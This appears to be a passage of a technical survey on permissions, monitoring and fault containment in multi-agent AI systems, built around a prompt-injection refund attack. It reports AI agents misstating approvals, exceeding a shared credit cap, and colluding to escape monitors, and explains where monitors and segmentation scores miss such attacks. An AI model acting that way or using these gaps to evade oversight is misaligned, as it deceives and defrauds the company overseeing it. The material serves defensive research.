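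For Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had no unique smallest set, depending on how the user or application signs in. The highest figure rests on only 24 tasks. For Google, the share was 3.2%. These rates describe the tasks in the tables, and the mix of tasks that real agents do could be quite different.

The choice between minimal sets can matter a great deal. To read the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database service, an agent can hold either of two scopes:

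| | Operations | Operations that change something | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery scope | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| Read-only cloud scope | 565 | 61 | 27 |

An operator worried about leaks would probably prefer the BigQuery scope, and one worried about sabotage the read-only scope. In another case, either of two minimal permissions would let an agent edit a message in Microsoft Teams, but one covered 6 operations and the other covered 265.

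Tools that compute permissions tend to hide this choice. According to Xu, MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues' 2025 system, works out which scopes contain others across ten applications. It then picks the sufficient set with the lowest penalty, using penalties that its designers assign, and asks the user to approve it. The MiniScope paper does not discuss whether more than one set can have the lowest penalty. Microsoft's own scale, which rates permissions from 1 to 4, is little help either, because it gave the same rating to most of the pairs that Xu could not rank (67.4% in one of the two main sign-in modes and 74.4% in the other).

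Xu also asked six leading language models to choose from lists that mixed minimal sets with larger ones. The models chose a minimal set 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option on the list was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, how many of them change something, the number of services, and access to administrative functions.

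Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the permissions. So no algorithm can set permissions for a group of agents from the graph alone, because someone first has to decide whether letting the agents read too much is worse than letting them change too much.

### Valid permissions and an unauthorised result

Even if every agent's permissions are carefully chosen, the agents can together produce something the company wouldn't authorise. Suppose a support employee may look up orders, which show selling prices, but may not know the company's profit margins. The employee asks O why a product is often out of stock. O gets sales figures from S2 and supplier prices from F1, then writes an answer that reveals the margin. S2 and F1 both acted within their permissions, and no attacker was involved.

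*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes the general problem of keeping a whole chain of work within its authority as agents delegate tasks, fetch data and combine results. Tallam calls this authorization propagation and divides it into three parts.

- **Transitive delegation:** how much of the requester's authority each agent in the chain should have. If O passes on all of the employee's rights, every agent gets more than it needs. If each agent uses only its own rights, F1 may fetch something for an employee who could not have asked for it directly.
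- **Aggregation inference:** whether a combination of permitted facts is itself permitted. The profit margin is an example.
- **Temporal validity:** whether a permission still holds when an agent uses it. A manager may withdraw approval for a refund after S3 has checked it but before F3 approves the payment.

Withdrawing a permission in time is difficult because agents work quickly. If a permission expires after a minute, an agent that makes ten calls a second could make 600 calls after the operator has decided to withdraw the permission. Tallam cites work by Parakhin that limits the number of uses instead. If the agent has to renew a permission after five uses, it can make at most five such calls, however fast it works.

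In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities before a purchase. The agent that retrieves documents can open the deal files but not a restricted committee memo about a possible further liability. Blocking the memo is correct, but if another agent then presents the summary as complete, the analyst may misjudge the price. A permission system therefore has to disclose that it withheld something without revealing what.

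Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, describes a few real failures but doesn't measure how common they are. In one, a business AI platform tried to restrict a user's session to a single workspace. When the restriction failed, the software silently continued with access that was not limited to the workspace. This could happen without an attacker, and the fix was to refuse the request whenever the restriction failed. Tallam also cites an attack that split forbidden requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios.

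Groups help prevent forbidden combinations of facts only when the combination crosses a group boundary. If finance data never left finance, O could not reveal the margin to support. But F1, F2 and F3 might also combine facts in a way the company forbids, and a single permission set for finance would not stop them.

### Narrowing authority at each delegation

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a partial answer. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions it may not take (*X*). When one agent delegates to another, software outside the models combines the scope of the delegating agent with the scope that goes with the recipient's role:

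(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The recipient gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and is bound by every ban in either one. Authority therefore never grows along the chain. The software also carries running limits, such as those on irreversible actions, from agent to agent, so an agent can't escape a limit by passing the work on.

Narrowing stops the refund attack, but it also blocks every legitimate bank refund. S3 may issue refunds, while F2's role is to draft payments. If S3 delegates to F2, their permitted actions don't overlap, so F2 can't draft the payment. To restore legitimate refunds, the company has to give S3 authority over bank payments that it can pass to F2, and then the attack works again. Narrowing does make the company state explicitly that support has some authority over payments, which the original arrangement left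 hidden in a message.

The formula also requires the orchestrator, O, to have authority for all six kinds of action if it is to delegate them all, because no agent can receive authority that the agent above it lacks. The formula does not distinguish between authority to use a permission and authority to pass it on, so the operator needs another control to keep O from acting directly.

The bans on combinations address aggregation. Before each action, the software checks what has already happened in the session. An agent that has read a confidential document can then lose the right to send external email, although it normally has permission to do both. Muruaga proves that no banned combination can get through if the list of bans is complete and the software admits actions one at a time. A complete list is hard to write, because even 160 tools, the number in PRISM's benchmarks, form 12,720 pairs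 to consider. Muruaga reduces the number by sorting tools into broader types of action, but this makes the bans less precise.

Separation of duties needs a slightly different rule. The company wants to prevent one agent from both drafting and approving a payment, and the simplest way is to leave approval out of F2's scope. Banning drafting and approving in the same session would stop every payment, because each payment needs both.

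Muruaga tested the controls by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the test didn't depend on a model falling for an attack. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents under attack, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain, to zero. A further check, which compares each action with the declared purpose of the session, reduced the success rate of destruction from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. However, the agents' performance on legitimate tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

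Muruaga leaves the details of each tool call to other defences. That matters for the refund attack, because a false refund and a genuine one consist of the same actions in the same order and differ only in the amount and the account number.

### Permissions by group, by agent or by task

An operator can attach permissions to a group, to an agent or to a task. The table shows how many grants each choice would create in the example.

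| Unit | Grants in the example | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 18 at all times | two sets to write and review | one agent can draft and approve a payment |
| Agent | 6 at all times | each agent has only its own tool | one set per agent, open even when the agent has no work |
| Task | 3 while the company pays an invoice | no permissions open between tasks | something has to choose and withdraw permissions each time |

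The main argument for groups is that they make permissions easier to maintain. Network engineers have faced the same choice between fine and coarse divisions. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), planning guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains how to divide a network into small zones with their own access rules. Fine divisions make it harder for an attacker to move between machines, but they are also harder to design and maintain. Coarse divisions are easier to manage but may need extra protection and monitoring because an attacker can move more freely within them. The guidance doesn't measure how much harder fine divisions are to maintain or how much extra protection coarse ones need.

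Scoping by agent suits systems in which each agent has one stable job. It becomes laborious with hundreds of agents, although copies of the same agent can share a role. It also leaves permissions active when they aren't needed, so S3 could issue a refund even when none is due.

Scoping by task closes that gap, and evidence suggests it can work without much loss of function, at least in simulations. PRISM, which ties its roles to kinds of task, completed almost as many tasks as an agent with full access. Requesting permissions one step at a time also need not lead to a larger total. Xu simulated 23,448 Google workflows in which an agent took the narrowest permission available at each step. In 98.8% to 99.5% of them, the agent ended up with the same permissions as if it had planned the whole workflow in advance.

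The hard part is identifying the task. PRISM's program chose the right role 94.6% of the time. In the 6.8% of sessions where it was unsure, it granted only the tools shared by the two most likely roles and asked the user about the rest. It would ask more often if new kinds of task became common, and people who see many such requests may start approving them without reading them. An attacker could also influence the choice. If S1 writes the task description after reading a customer's email, text planted in the email may affect the task's permissions.

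The three units can work together if the group's permission set is an upper limit instead of a grant. The company could rule that no support agent may ever approve payments, give each agent only its own tool, and activate that tool only for tasks that need it. An agent could then use a tool only if the group, agent and task rules all allowed it. If an administrator gave S2 the approval tool by mistake, the group limit would block it. This keeps the main advantage of groups, having few rules to review, and avoids 12 unnecessary grants, but it still doesn't stop the refund attack.

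Whatever the unit, the operator has to find out which permissions the agents need without halting their work. CISA suggests making a first list of dependencies from observed communications, then checking that it is complete. The operator then runs the new rules in a permissive mode, which reports violations but does not block them. As with the graph's time window, a short trial can miss rare work. If there are ten bank refunds a month, a one-week trial has a 7% chance of including none, and the operator would then block the S3–F2 link without any warning.

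### Labels that follow the data

All these permissions depend on the agent's identity or task, while information-flow control bases permissions on what the agent has read. It attaches a sensitivity label to data, copies the label to whatever the data influences, and restricts what an agent with that label may do. For example, if S1 reads a customer's bank details, it might lose the right to send external email.

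The weakness of this approach is label creep. A language model may use anything in its input, so a cautious system must assume that a sensitive item influenced everything the agent produced after reading it. Suppose S1 sends the bank details to S3 through O. O now has the label, and so will its next message to S2, even if that message concerns a different customer. Soon every agent that works with O has the label, and the system may block ordinary work. If S1 had sent the details directly to S3, O would not have received the label.

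Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how the arrangement of agents affects this. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls needed the results of others. They divided the calls among five agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or passed on labelled data, kept the label for the rest of the task. The main measure, utility loss, was the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran while the agent had it.

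They ran each arrangement 10 million times. To separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the task, they measured its excess loss, which is the difference from an ideal network that linked exactly the agents that needed one another's results. The table shows the four standard arrangements with four sensitive calls per task. Density is the share of possible links that exist.

| Arrangement | Links | Density | Excess loss |
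|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh (every pair linked) | 10 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| Ring | 5 | 0.50 | about 3 points |
| Hierarchy (two managers and a supervisor) | 7 | 0.25 | about 4 points |
| Star (one orchestrator) | 5 | 0.33 | about 5 points |

Across these four networks and five random ones, the rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always lost less. With fewer links, data has to pass through more agents, and each of them picks up the label. The ring and the star have the same number of links, but in the star everything passes through one agent.

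The correlation is strong but is based on only nine networks, and no language model took part in the simulation. Utility loss is also an indirect measure, because a real policy would block only some of the labelled calls. The simulation does show that, under cautious labelling, routing alone spreads labels to agents that do not need the data.

Gregory and colleagues also tested putting the sensitive tools on a few agents instead of scattering them, which is similar to grouping. Total loss fell in every arrangement because fewer agents picked up the label at its source, but the excess loss rose in the arrangements that lacked some of the ideal links. As an invented example, suppose concentrating the tools cuts the loss from 76% to 60% in the ideal network and from 80% to 70% in a star. The star's excess loss then grows from 4 points to 10. Concentrating sensitive tools is still worthwhile,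 but an operator who leaves all the routing to one orchestrator loses part of the benefit.

The operator wants few links between agents to contain a fault, because each link needs a guard, but many direct links to limit label creep, so that data doesn't pass through agents that have no use for it. Spreading the same work over more agents also reduced utility loss in the simulation, but a mesh of 20 agents has 190 links, compared with 10 for a mesh of five.

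Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparse random network as a compromise, with an expected 70% fewer links than a mesh. But the network in their five-agent example has a density of 0.7, which is only 30% fewer links than the mesh. The researchers discarded networks that were not connected, and a 70% reduction would leave three links, but connecting five agents takes at least four.

Even the ideal network had substantial losses, so the operator also needs a safe way to remove labels. In the example, a simple program could copy only the order number from a customer's email and pass it to S2 without the label. A number in a fixed format, unlike a free-text summary by S1, has little room for a secret or an instruction.

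### A score for segmentation, and its blind spot

An operator who has restricted the links may want a number to show how well the agents are separated. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, proposes one for computer networks. Segmentedness is the share of node pairs that may not communicate directly. With *n* nodes and *E* permitted links, it equals

1 − *E*/[*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

The example with O has seven nodes and 21 pairs. Thirteen pairs are linked and eight are forbidden, so it scores 8/21, or 0.38. But any two agents without a direct link can still communicate through O. The refund attack needs only a path, not a direct link, so forbidding those eight pairs offers little protection.

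Two other arrangements of the same seven nodes show the problem more clearly. In the first, the six agents communicate only with O. In the second, finance and support each keep their three internal links, nothing connects the teams, and O has no links. Both arrangements have six links, so both score 15/21, or 0.71. A fault can spread from any agent to any other in the first arrangement, but only within its team in the second.

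The score becomes more misleading as a star grows. An orchestrator linked to 100 agents forms a network with 100 of 5,050 possible links, which scores 0.98. Dube suggests that financial firms might aim for at least 0.6. He acknowledges that the score doesn't account for movement through several nodes or the weaknesses of hubs, and chose it because it is easy to interpret and estimate. Testing 97 randomly chosen pairs estimates the score to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, for a network of any size.

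A sample of that size can show that a system has become much more open since the last check, but it is very unlikely to find a single dangerous link. A system of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs, so 97 random tests have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including any particular pair.

Segmentedness equals 1 minus density, so the rank correlation of −0.96 between density and utility loss in the simulation by Gregory and colleagues is a correlation of +0.96 between segmentedness and utility loss. An operator who tried to raise segmentedness could make label creep worse and, by sending traffic through a hub, leave every agent able to reach every other.

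A better score for containment would count the pairs with no path between them. The star would then score 0, and the two separate teams would still score 0.71. However, this score would understate containment, because it treats every path as usable. Even if O had only a narrow routing mandate, the path from S1 to F2 would count in full.

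## Monitoring by group

Every agent in the refund attack uses a permission that its job requires, so the operator has to detect the attack from how the agents use those permissions. A monitor is a program, often another language model, that examines agents' actions and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The operator can assign a monitor to each agent, each boundary link or each group.

An agent's monitor sees that agent's inputs and outputs. S1's monitor has the best chance of recognising prompt injection because it would see both the planted text in the email and the summary S1 wrote from it. F3's monitor would see a routine payment draft that matches a request.

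A monitor on the S3–F2 link has far less to read and can stop the request before any money moves. But it sees the amount and the account number without the email they came from. It also misses attacks that don't cross the link, such as when F1 passes a false invoice to F2 inside the same group, or when the false account number reaches F2 through an edited customer record.

A group monitor can compare the records of several agents. Support's monitor could notice that S3 requested $4,800 even though S2 had never searched for the order and no manager had sent an approval. Finance's monitor would see a request, a draft and an approval that agree. Neither monitor would see the whole attack, but support's would have enough evidence to question the request.

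The table shows how many links each arrangement covers. A reading is one monitor watching one link, so a link that two monitors watch counts as two readings.

| One monitor for | Without O | With O in finance |
|---|---|---|
| each agent | 6 monitors, 7 of 7 links, 14 readings | 7 monitors, 13 of 13 links, 26 readings |
| each boundary link | 1 monitor, 1 of 7 links, 1 reading | 4 monitors, 4 of 13 links, 4 readings |
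| each group | 2 monitors, 7 of 7 links, 8 readings | 2 monitors, 13 of 13 links, 17 readings |

Boundary monitoring takes little effort only when few links cross between units. If the operator makes O a separate unit, seven of the 13 links cross a boundary. If each of O's links also carries five times as much traffic as each of the others, those seven carry 84% of all messages.

### How graph-based detectors score an agent

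Some detectors combine the content of messages with the interaction graph. Later work often starts from G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025 and which learns from runs with labelled attackers. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, build on its approach. Their detector works in three steps:

1. **Features.** After each round of dialogue, a text-embedding model turns every agent's reply into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. It does the same for the messages on each link.
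2. **Passing information along links.** A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours and of the links between them. Each further update lets information travel one link further.
3. **Scores.** A classifier turns each agent's final numbers into a probability that the agent is malicious.

In the six-agent graph, information about S1's reply reaches S2 and S3 after one update, F2 after two, and F1 and F3 after three. With O present, it reaches every agent within two updates.

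This mixing can make the source harder to identify. Suppose a crude detector gives S1 a suspicion of 1 and every other agent 0, then replaces each agent's value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. Without O, S1 and S2 both get 1/3 because each averages the same three agents, even though only S1 read the email. A neural network can learn to give more weight to an agent's own numbers, which helps distinguish S1 from S2.

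Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier detectors, including G-Safeguard, miss infected agents, which are honest agents that an attacker has persuaded to repeat something false. Their system, INFA-Guard, gives each agent one score for being an attacker and another for being infected. It also measures how much an agent's latest reply differs from its previous one, because a sudden change of position can indicate infection.

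During training, INFA-Guard adds a penalty when it predicts an infected agent with no suspicious neighbour:

*p* × (1 − *a*)² × (1 − *b*)².

Here *p* is the agent's probability of infection, *a* is the highest attacker probability among its neighbours, and *b* is their highest infection probability. If S3 has *p* = 0.9 while *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the penalty is 0.59. If S1's attacker probability rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.007.

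The penalty assumes that harmful information arrives over a link in the graph. If the information reaches F2 through a customer record that the graph omits, F2 may look infected while all its neighbours look clean. INFA-Guard may then reclassify F2 as harmless or treat a neighbour as suspect.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a message before the recipient processes it. The system represents each agent's role, memory, tools and history as numbers and adds the new message to the recipient's numbers. A graph neural network then simulates how the message's effect would spread. A decoder trained only on normal runs tries to reconstruct the result for each agent and for the system as a whole. An unusual message should produce a larger reconstruction error, and SAIGuard raises an alert if any error is too far above the median for normal runs.

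Shi and colleagues use a six-agent pilot to argue for the system-wide score. An attack changed no agent's numbers by more than 3.00%, but it changed the combined numbers by 51.78%. This gap may be due more to the arithmetic than to the attack. If the combined numbers are a plain average, changes of at most 3% can produce a 51.78% change only when the agents' normal values almost cancel out. For example, if two agents have values of 100 and −90, their average is 5. Changing each value by 3%, to 103 and −87.3, raises the average to 7.85, an increase of 57%.

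The paper's ablation, which removes one component at a time, is better evidence. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that were correct with the share of attacks caught. The full system scored 98.68%. Leaving the system-wide error out of training lowered the score to 97.76%, and removing the simulation lowered it to 95.95%.

None of the three detectors uses groups. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard score individual agents, while SAIGuard scores both individual agents and the whole system. Groups affect the results only indirectly, because less information spreads where there are few links. SAIGuard could easily be extended to score finance and support separately, but its experiments cover only individual agents and the whole system.

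Two newer systems, SAIGuard and INFA-Guard, both beat G-Safeguard in their developers' own tests. In one set of tests, Shi and colleagues used eight agents, four arrangements of links and four kinds of attack. On average, attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time without a defence, 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. Zhou and colleagues used InjecAgent, Zhan and colleagues' benchmark of malicious tool instructions. After three rounds of dialogue, the attack success rate was 67.5% without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard.

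These rates also depend on what each system does after an alert, so they don't measure detection alone, and they vary with the test. With G-Safeguard in place, memory attacks based on PoisonRAG, a method by Nazary and colleagues, succeeded 39.7% of the time in Shi and colleagues' experiments and 18.0% of the time in one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether the graph improves detection

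A better test of whether a graph is useful is to remove it, since beating another graph-based detector doesn't show that the graph helps. In the *EAIR* audit, the AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the planted problems with or without a graph. Researchers from LMU Munich, Microsoft and Notre Dame built five simulated company workflows for the audit, and 44 of the 100 runs contained the failure that the workflow was designed to provoke.

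| | Annotated graph | Bare graph | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target failures found | 44 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 44 of 44 |
| Mean input tokens per run | 304,377 | 278,635 | 356,637 |
| Mean time per run | 434 seconds | 482 seconds | 655 seconds |

The annotated graph included message summaries and labels for authority and permissions, while the bare graph showed only who interacted with whom, when and how. Scores were perfect in all three conditions, so a graph could not have improved detection, but harder failures might give a different result. Compared with no graph, the bare graph reduced the auditor's input by 21.9% and its time by 26.4%.

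The choice of model mattered much more. With the annotated graph and the same tools, Grok 4.20 Reasoning reported a problem in only 18 of the 44 runs. It often gave its verdict before receiving the output of its inspection commands.

Zhao tested roughly the reverse, using structure without content. Zhao used three standard graph neural networks to predict which runs had failed in six public collections of agent runs. The networks received the type of each step, whether it read or wrote data, and its position in the run, but no text. Zhao compared them with the simple model from the counterfeit test, which used only the run's size and four summary features.

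The networks averaged 0.70 to 0.71 and the simple model 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When Zhao trained them on five collections and tested them on the sixth, the simple model averaged 0.64. All three networks averaged lower, and some results were below chance. Zhao had not tuned the networks, so better ones may exist.

The links did carry some information. Two of the networks did better with real dependency links than with randomly rewired ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. The rewiring kept only the total number of links, so it was a weaker control than the counterfeit graphs. It is also unclear how far any of these results apply to security, because the labels recorded whether the task failed, and in the refund attack the agents complete their task.

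*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of detectors. The researchers, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Arizona, had teams of agents solve escape rooms made of puzzles with known answers, so a program could label each action as correct or wrong without human or AI judges. The comparison used 17,180 actions, about 20% of them wrong, by agents running on five language models. The table gives the scores on the same scale for the detectors the researchers highlight.

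| Information available for training | Graph-based detectors | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for all training actions | G-Safeguard 0.83 | XGBoost 0.88, Random Forest 0.86 |
| Labels for 5% of wrong actions | G-Safeguard 0.80 | DeepSAD 0.80 |
| Only correct actions | DOMINANT 0.70, TAM 0.42 | – |
| No labels or examples | – | Gemma 4 models 0.54–0.60 |

G-Safeguard's use of the graph gave it no advantage over XGBoost and Random Forest, which build decision trees from a table of features, such as token counts and text embeddings. Ma and colleagues conclude that designing detectors for multi-agent systems matters, but the results for trained detectors only partly support this. Graphs may be more useful when the operator has no labelled errors, which is likely in a new system. DOMINANT did best among detectors trained only on correct actions, but TAM, which also uses a graph, did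 worse than guessing.

The benchmark also shows that the start of a problem is easy to miss. When one puzzle contained several wrong actions, detectors were generally less likely to catch the first than they were to catch the same kind of action elsewhere. They were more likely to catch the ones in the middle. These were ordinary errors that no agent was trying to hide, but if attacks follow the same pattern, an alert about F2 may be the first sign of a problem that began with S1.

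### Behaviour that is visible only in the aggregate

Some violations consist entirely of permitted actions. In one *EAIR* workflow, several service agents could each give a customer credit within their own limits, but the customer's total for the quarter was not supposed to exceed $40. The agents broke this shared cap in 47 of 60 runs. In one case, four agents gave credits totaling $54.99. A separate monitor for each agent would have found nothing wrong unless it also tracked the credits given by the others.

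Adding up the payments solves this without a language model or a clustering algorithm. After the researchers added a check on the customer's running total, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap. But in some of those runs, the auditor found that after finance rejected a request, another agent issued the credit under its own authority. The total stayed within the cap, so a monitor that only added up payments would have missed this.

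Such a check should cover all the agents that share a limit, who may not all belong to one group. In the running example, S3 could refund an order through the shop while F2 sends a bank payment for the same complaint. The totals for support and finance might both look normal, so the check has to add up refunds per customer across both groups.

Information can also change gradually as it passes between agents. In another *EAIR* workflow, a finance manager personally favoured an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. A summary dropped that qualification, a later record marked the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether someone had approved or even submitted the request. A monitor that compared only neighbouring steps might accept each small change, but one that compared the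 email with the original meeting could find the error.

Several messages can also support a bad decision together. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, measures this with *h*, the log-odds that an agent will take a chosen action instead of an alternative. If *M* is the full set of messages and *i* is one of them, then

- necessity = *h*(*M*) − *h*(*M* without *i*)
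- sufficiency = *h*(*i* alone) − *h*(no messages).

Suppose S3 and O both tell F2 that a manager has approved a refund. If *h* is 3 when F2 sees either message or both, and −3 when it sees neither, each message has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 6. A monitor that removed one message at a time would detect no effect from either, but removing both would reduce the chance of a payment from about 95% to about 5%.

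Chidichimo tested this method on 1,670 conversations with planted messages that favoured a forbidden action. Agents took the action 93% of the time. Removing the most necessary message lowered the rate to 45%, while removing the set of messages selected by the method lowered it to 6%. When three messages each gave enough support for the action on their own, the rate was 99% after removing one of them and 10% after removing the selected set. The method worked less well in longer conversations, and it often failed to find all the messages when several were needed together.

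Each of these sets contains messages that influence one decision, so it doesn't have to match a group of agents. In the example, finance's monitor would see both messages because each one crosses into finance or comes from O, but it might not see the email that led to them.

### Whether a group baseline reveals a change or absorbs it

A group monitor often needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour for comparison. Averaging over a group partly cancels out random differences between agents. Suppose a company runs many copies of S3, and all of them start issuing slightly larger refunds, with an increase of half a standard deviation of one copy's usual variation. If an alert requires a change of three standard deviations, no single copy is likely to trigger it. With *n* independent copies, the standard deviation of the average is smaller by a factor of √*n*, so the same increase equals 0.5√*n*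 standard deviations and reaches the threshold at 36 copies.

The copies are unlikely to be independent, because they run on the same model and may react to the same event in the same way. If the correlation between any two copies is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average across all copies is at least √0.1, or 32%, of a single copy's. The increase therefore never exceeds 1.58 standard deviations of the average, however many copies there are.

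Shared drift, a gradual change that affects the whole group, can also disappear into the baseline. Suppose the average refund for all copies of S3 rises by 2% a week, so that after a year it is 2.8 times its original size. Three baselines would give very different results:

| Baseline | Apparent change after a year |
|---|---|
| The other copies this week | none |
| The previous four weeks | 5% |
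| The first week of the year | 180% |

Only the fixed baseline reveals the drift, but it would also raise an alert if the company had started selling more expensive products. The operator needs outside information, such as the value of the orders, to tell these cases apart.

Collusion, in which agents cooperate to break a rule or evade a monitor, creates a similar problem. If F3 starts approving every draft from F2 without checking, finance's monitor might detect that rejections have stopped, but if F3 has done this since the company started recording, a rejection rate of zero is part of the baseline. SAIGuard's use of medians limits the effect of a few bad runs, but it doesn't help if most of the baseline runs contain the same behaviour. A more reliable test is to send F3 a deliberately faulty draft, with payment disabled, and see whether F3 rejects it.

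The choice of groups can make collusion harder to detect. Agents that exchange many messages while colluding may end up in the same group, so their behaviour becomes part of the baseline used to detect it. If they are in different groups, each monitor sees only part of the exchange.

### Reading the content

Arguably, monitors succeed by reading what agents write and do, and structure mainly tells them where to look. *EAIR* supports this view, since its auditor found the same target failures without a graph, although it needed more time and input. One of Chidichimo's comparisons also supports it. At one alert setting, about 72% of the warnings GPT-6 Astra gave before an agent acted were correct, while monitors that also saw the logged action were correct almost every time. A monitor on the payment tool may therefore be more useful than one that watches the whole group's traffic, provided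 it can hold a payment while it checks.

Directing attention still matters when there is too much to read. Chidichimo describes a July 2026 intrusion involving about 1,200 communicating OpenAI agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, and reports that the volume made it hard to reconstruct who had done what. At *EAIR*'s average rates, auditing 1,000 runs would take about 357 million input tokens without a graph and 279 million with a bare one.

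For the refund attack, the payment monitor would need to read F3's approval, F2's draft, S3's request, S1's summary and the original email. The interaction graph can help the monitor find these five records among thousands of others. A rule that limits each monitor to its own group's logs would prevent it from reading the email.

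## Containing a fault: fixed groups or a boundary computed at the alert

Suppose a monitor flags the false $4,800 refund before the bank has sent the money. The operator can close a boundary they drew in advance, such as the one between support and finance, or use the logs to trace where the false refund has gone and stop only the work it has reached. Closing a fixed boundary is quick and needs no logs, but it comes too late if the fault has already crossed. Tracing can follow the fault across any boundary, but only as far as the logs are complete and up to date.

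### How sealed groups limit an outbreak

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a model from epidemiology to estimate what fixed groups can achieve. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve system, and they describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative.

The model depends on the branching ratio, β, which is the mean number of links per agent multiplied by the chance that a fault passes along a link. If β is below 1, an affected agent passes the fault to fewer than one other agent on average, and the fault dies out after reaching a few agents. If β is above 1, the fault may reach a large share of the system, *S*.

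To find *S*, consider the agents that escape. An agent has on average β*S* links that would bring it the fault from an affected neighbour. In a large random network, the chance of having no such link is e^(−β*S*). The share of agents that escape is 1 − *S*, so

*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*).

In a system of 300 agents with an average of six links each, where each link passes on a fault with a probability of 0.3, β is 1.8 and *S* is 0.73. An outbreak that takes off therefore reaches about 220 agents. A fault that starts at a random agent also has a 73% chance of taking off.

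If the agents are divided into six sealed groups of 50, and each agent still has six links, all inside its own group, the ratio inside each group is still 1.8. An outbreak still reaches 73% of the agents it can get to, but that is now only about 37 agents. In general, *m* sealed groups of equal size limit an outbreak from a single starting point to a share *S*/*m* of the system. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 4,000 agents with a ratio of 2 and got almost exactly the predicted sizes. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the formula's assumptions, because the simulation used the same ones.

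To make a fault less likely to spread widely inside a group, the operator has to reduce β, the chance of transmission, which sealing the groups does not do. Halving β to 0.15 would bring the ratio down to 0.9, and no large outbreak could occur even without groups. Nagaraj and Lee suggest running agents on different models, so that an attack written for one model is less likely to work on another.

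### A few boundary links are enough to undo the seal

Real groups are rarely sealed, because support has to ask finance for refunds. Suppose each of the six groups has some boundary links, placed at random, and an outbreak has taken off in one group. For a boundary link to start a large outbreak in another group, three things have to happen:

1. The agent at the near end is affected (probability 0.73).
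2. The fault passes along the link (0.3).
3. The agent at the far end starts an outbreak that takes off (0.73).

Multiplying these gives 0.16 per link. With six boundary links per group, an affected group starts a large outbreak in 0.97 other groups on average, so the spread between groups tends to die out. With seven, the average is 1.13, and outbreaks can spread from group to group as they do from agent to agent.

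This threshold is approximate. If every group had exactly seven boundary links, the fault would arrive through one of them and could spread through only the other six, so the operator could allow each group one more. A system of six groups also has no sharp threshold. With an average of seven links per group, an outbreak that takes off would reach about three of the six groups, or around 105 agents. That is nearly three times as many as with sealed groups, but less than half as many as with no groups.

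With seven boundary links per group, the whole system would have 21 boundary links and 900 links inside groups, so only 2.3% of all links would cross a boundary. Modularity would be 0.81, which looks like an excellent division. An operator who judged containment by that score would think the groups were almost sealed.

### What the random network leaves out

The model places links at random, which makes hubs rare. Suppose 300 agents communicate only with one orchestrator, and the chance of transmission is still 0.3. The mean number of links is about two, so β is 0.6 and the model predicts that every fault will die out. Yet a fault that reaches the orchestrator would spread directly to about 90 agents. The branching ratio is therefore a poor guide to how faults spread in systems with hubs, where operators most need guidance.

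Spread among agents is uneven in practice too, so the average number of infections per agent poorly describes both the agents that infect no others and those that infect many. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studies attacks that move between agents' memories, 43% of the agents infected by time step 30 infected no others, while the top 20% caused 62% of the infections.

An operator also has to estimate the chance of transmission. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends estimating the ratio for each deployment, because shared causes, repeated contacts and policy checks all shift the threshold. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) shows one way to collect the data. Its researchers planted a random codeword in systems of five agents and counted the agents whose output contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each arrangement of links. An operator could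 safely run the same test in a live system, but the estimate would be rough, because an agent that repeats a meaningless word might still refuse to send money.

Even a perfect seal around a group protects the others only if the fault starts in that group alone. An attacker who emails all six groups can start an outbreak in each, and the total spread is then as large as it would be without groups. A faulty update to a model that every agent uses has the same effect.

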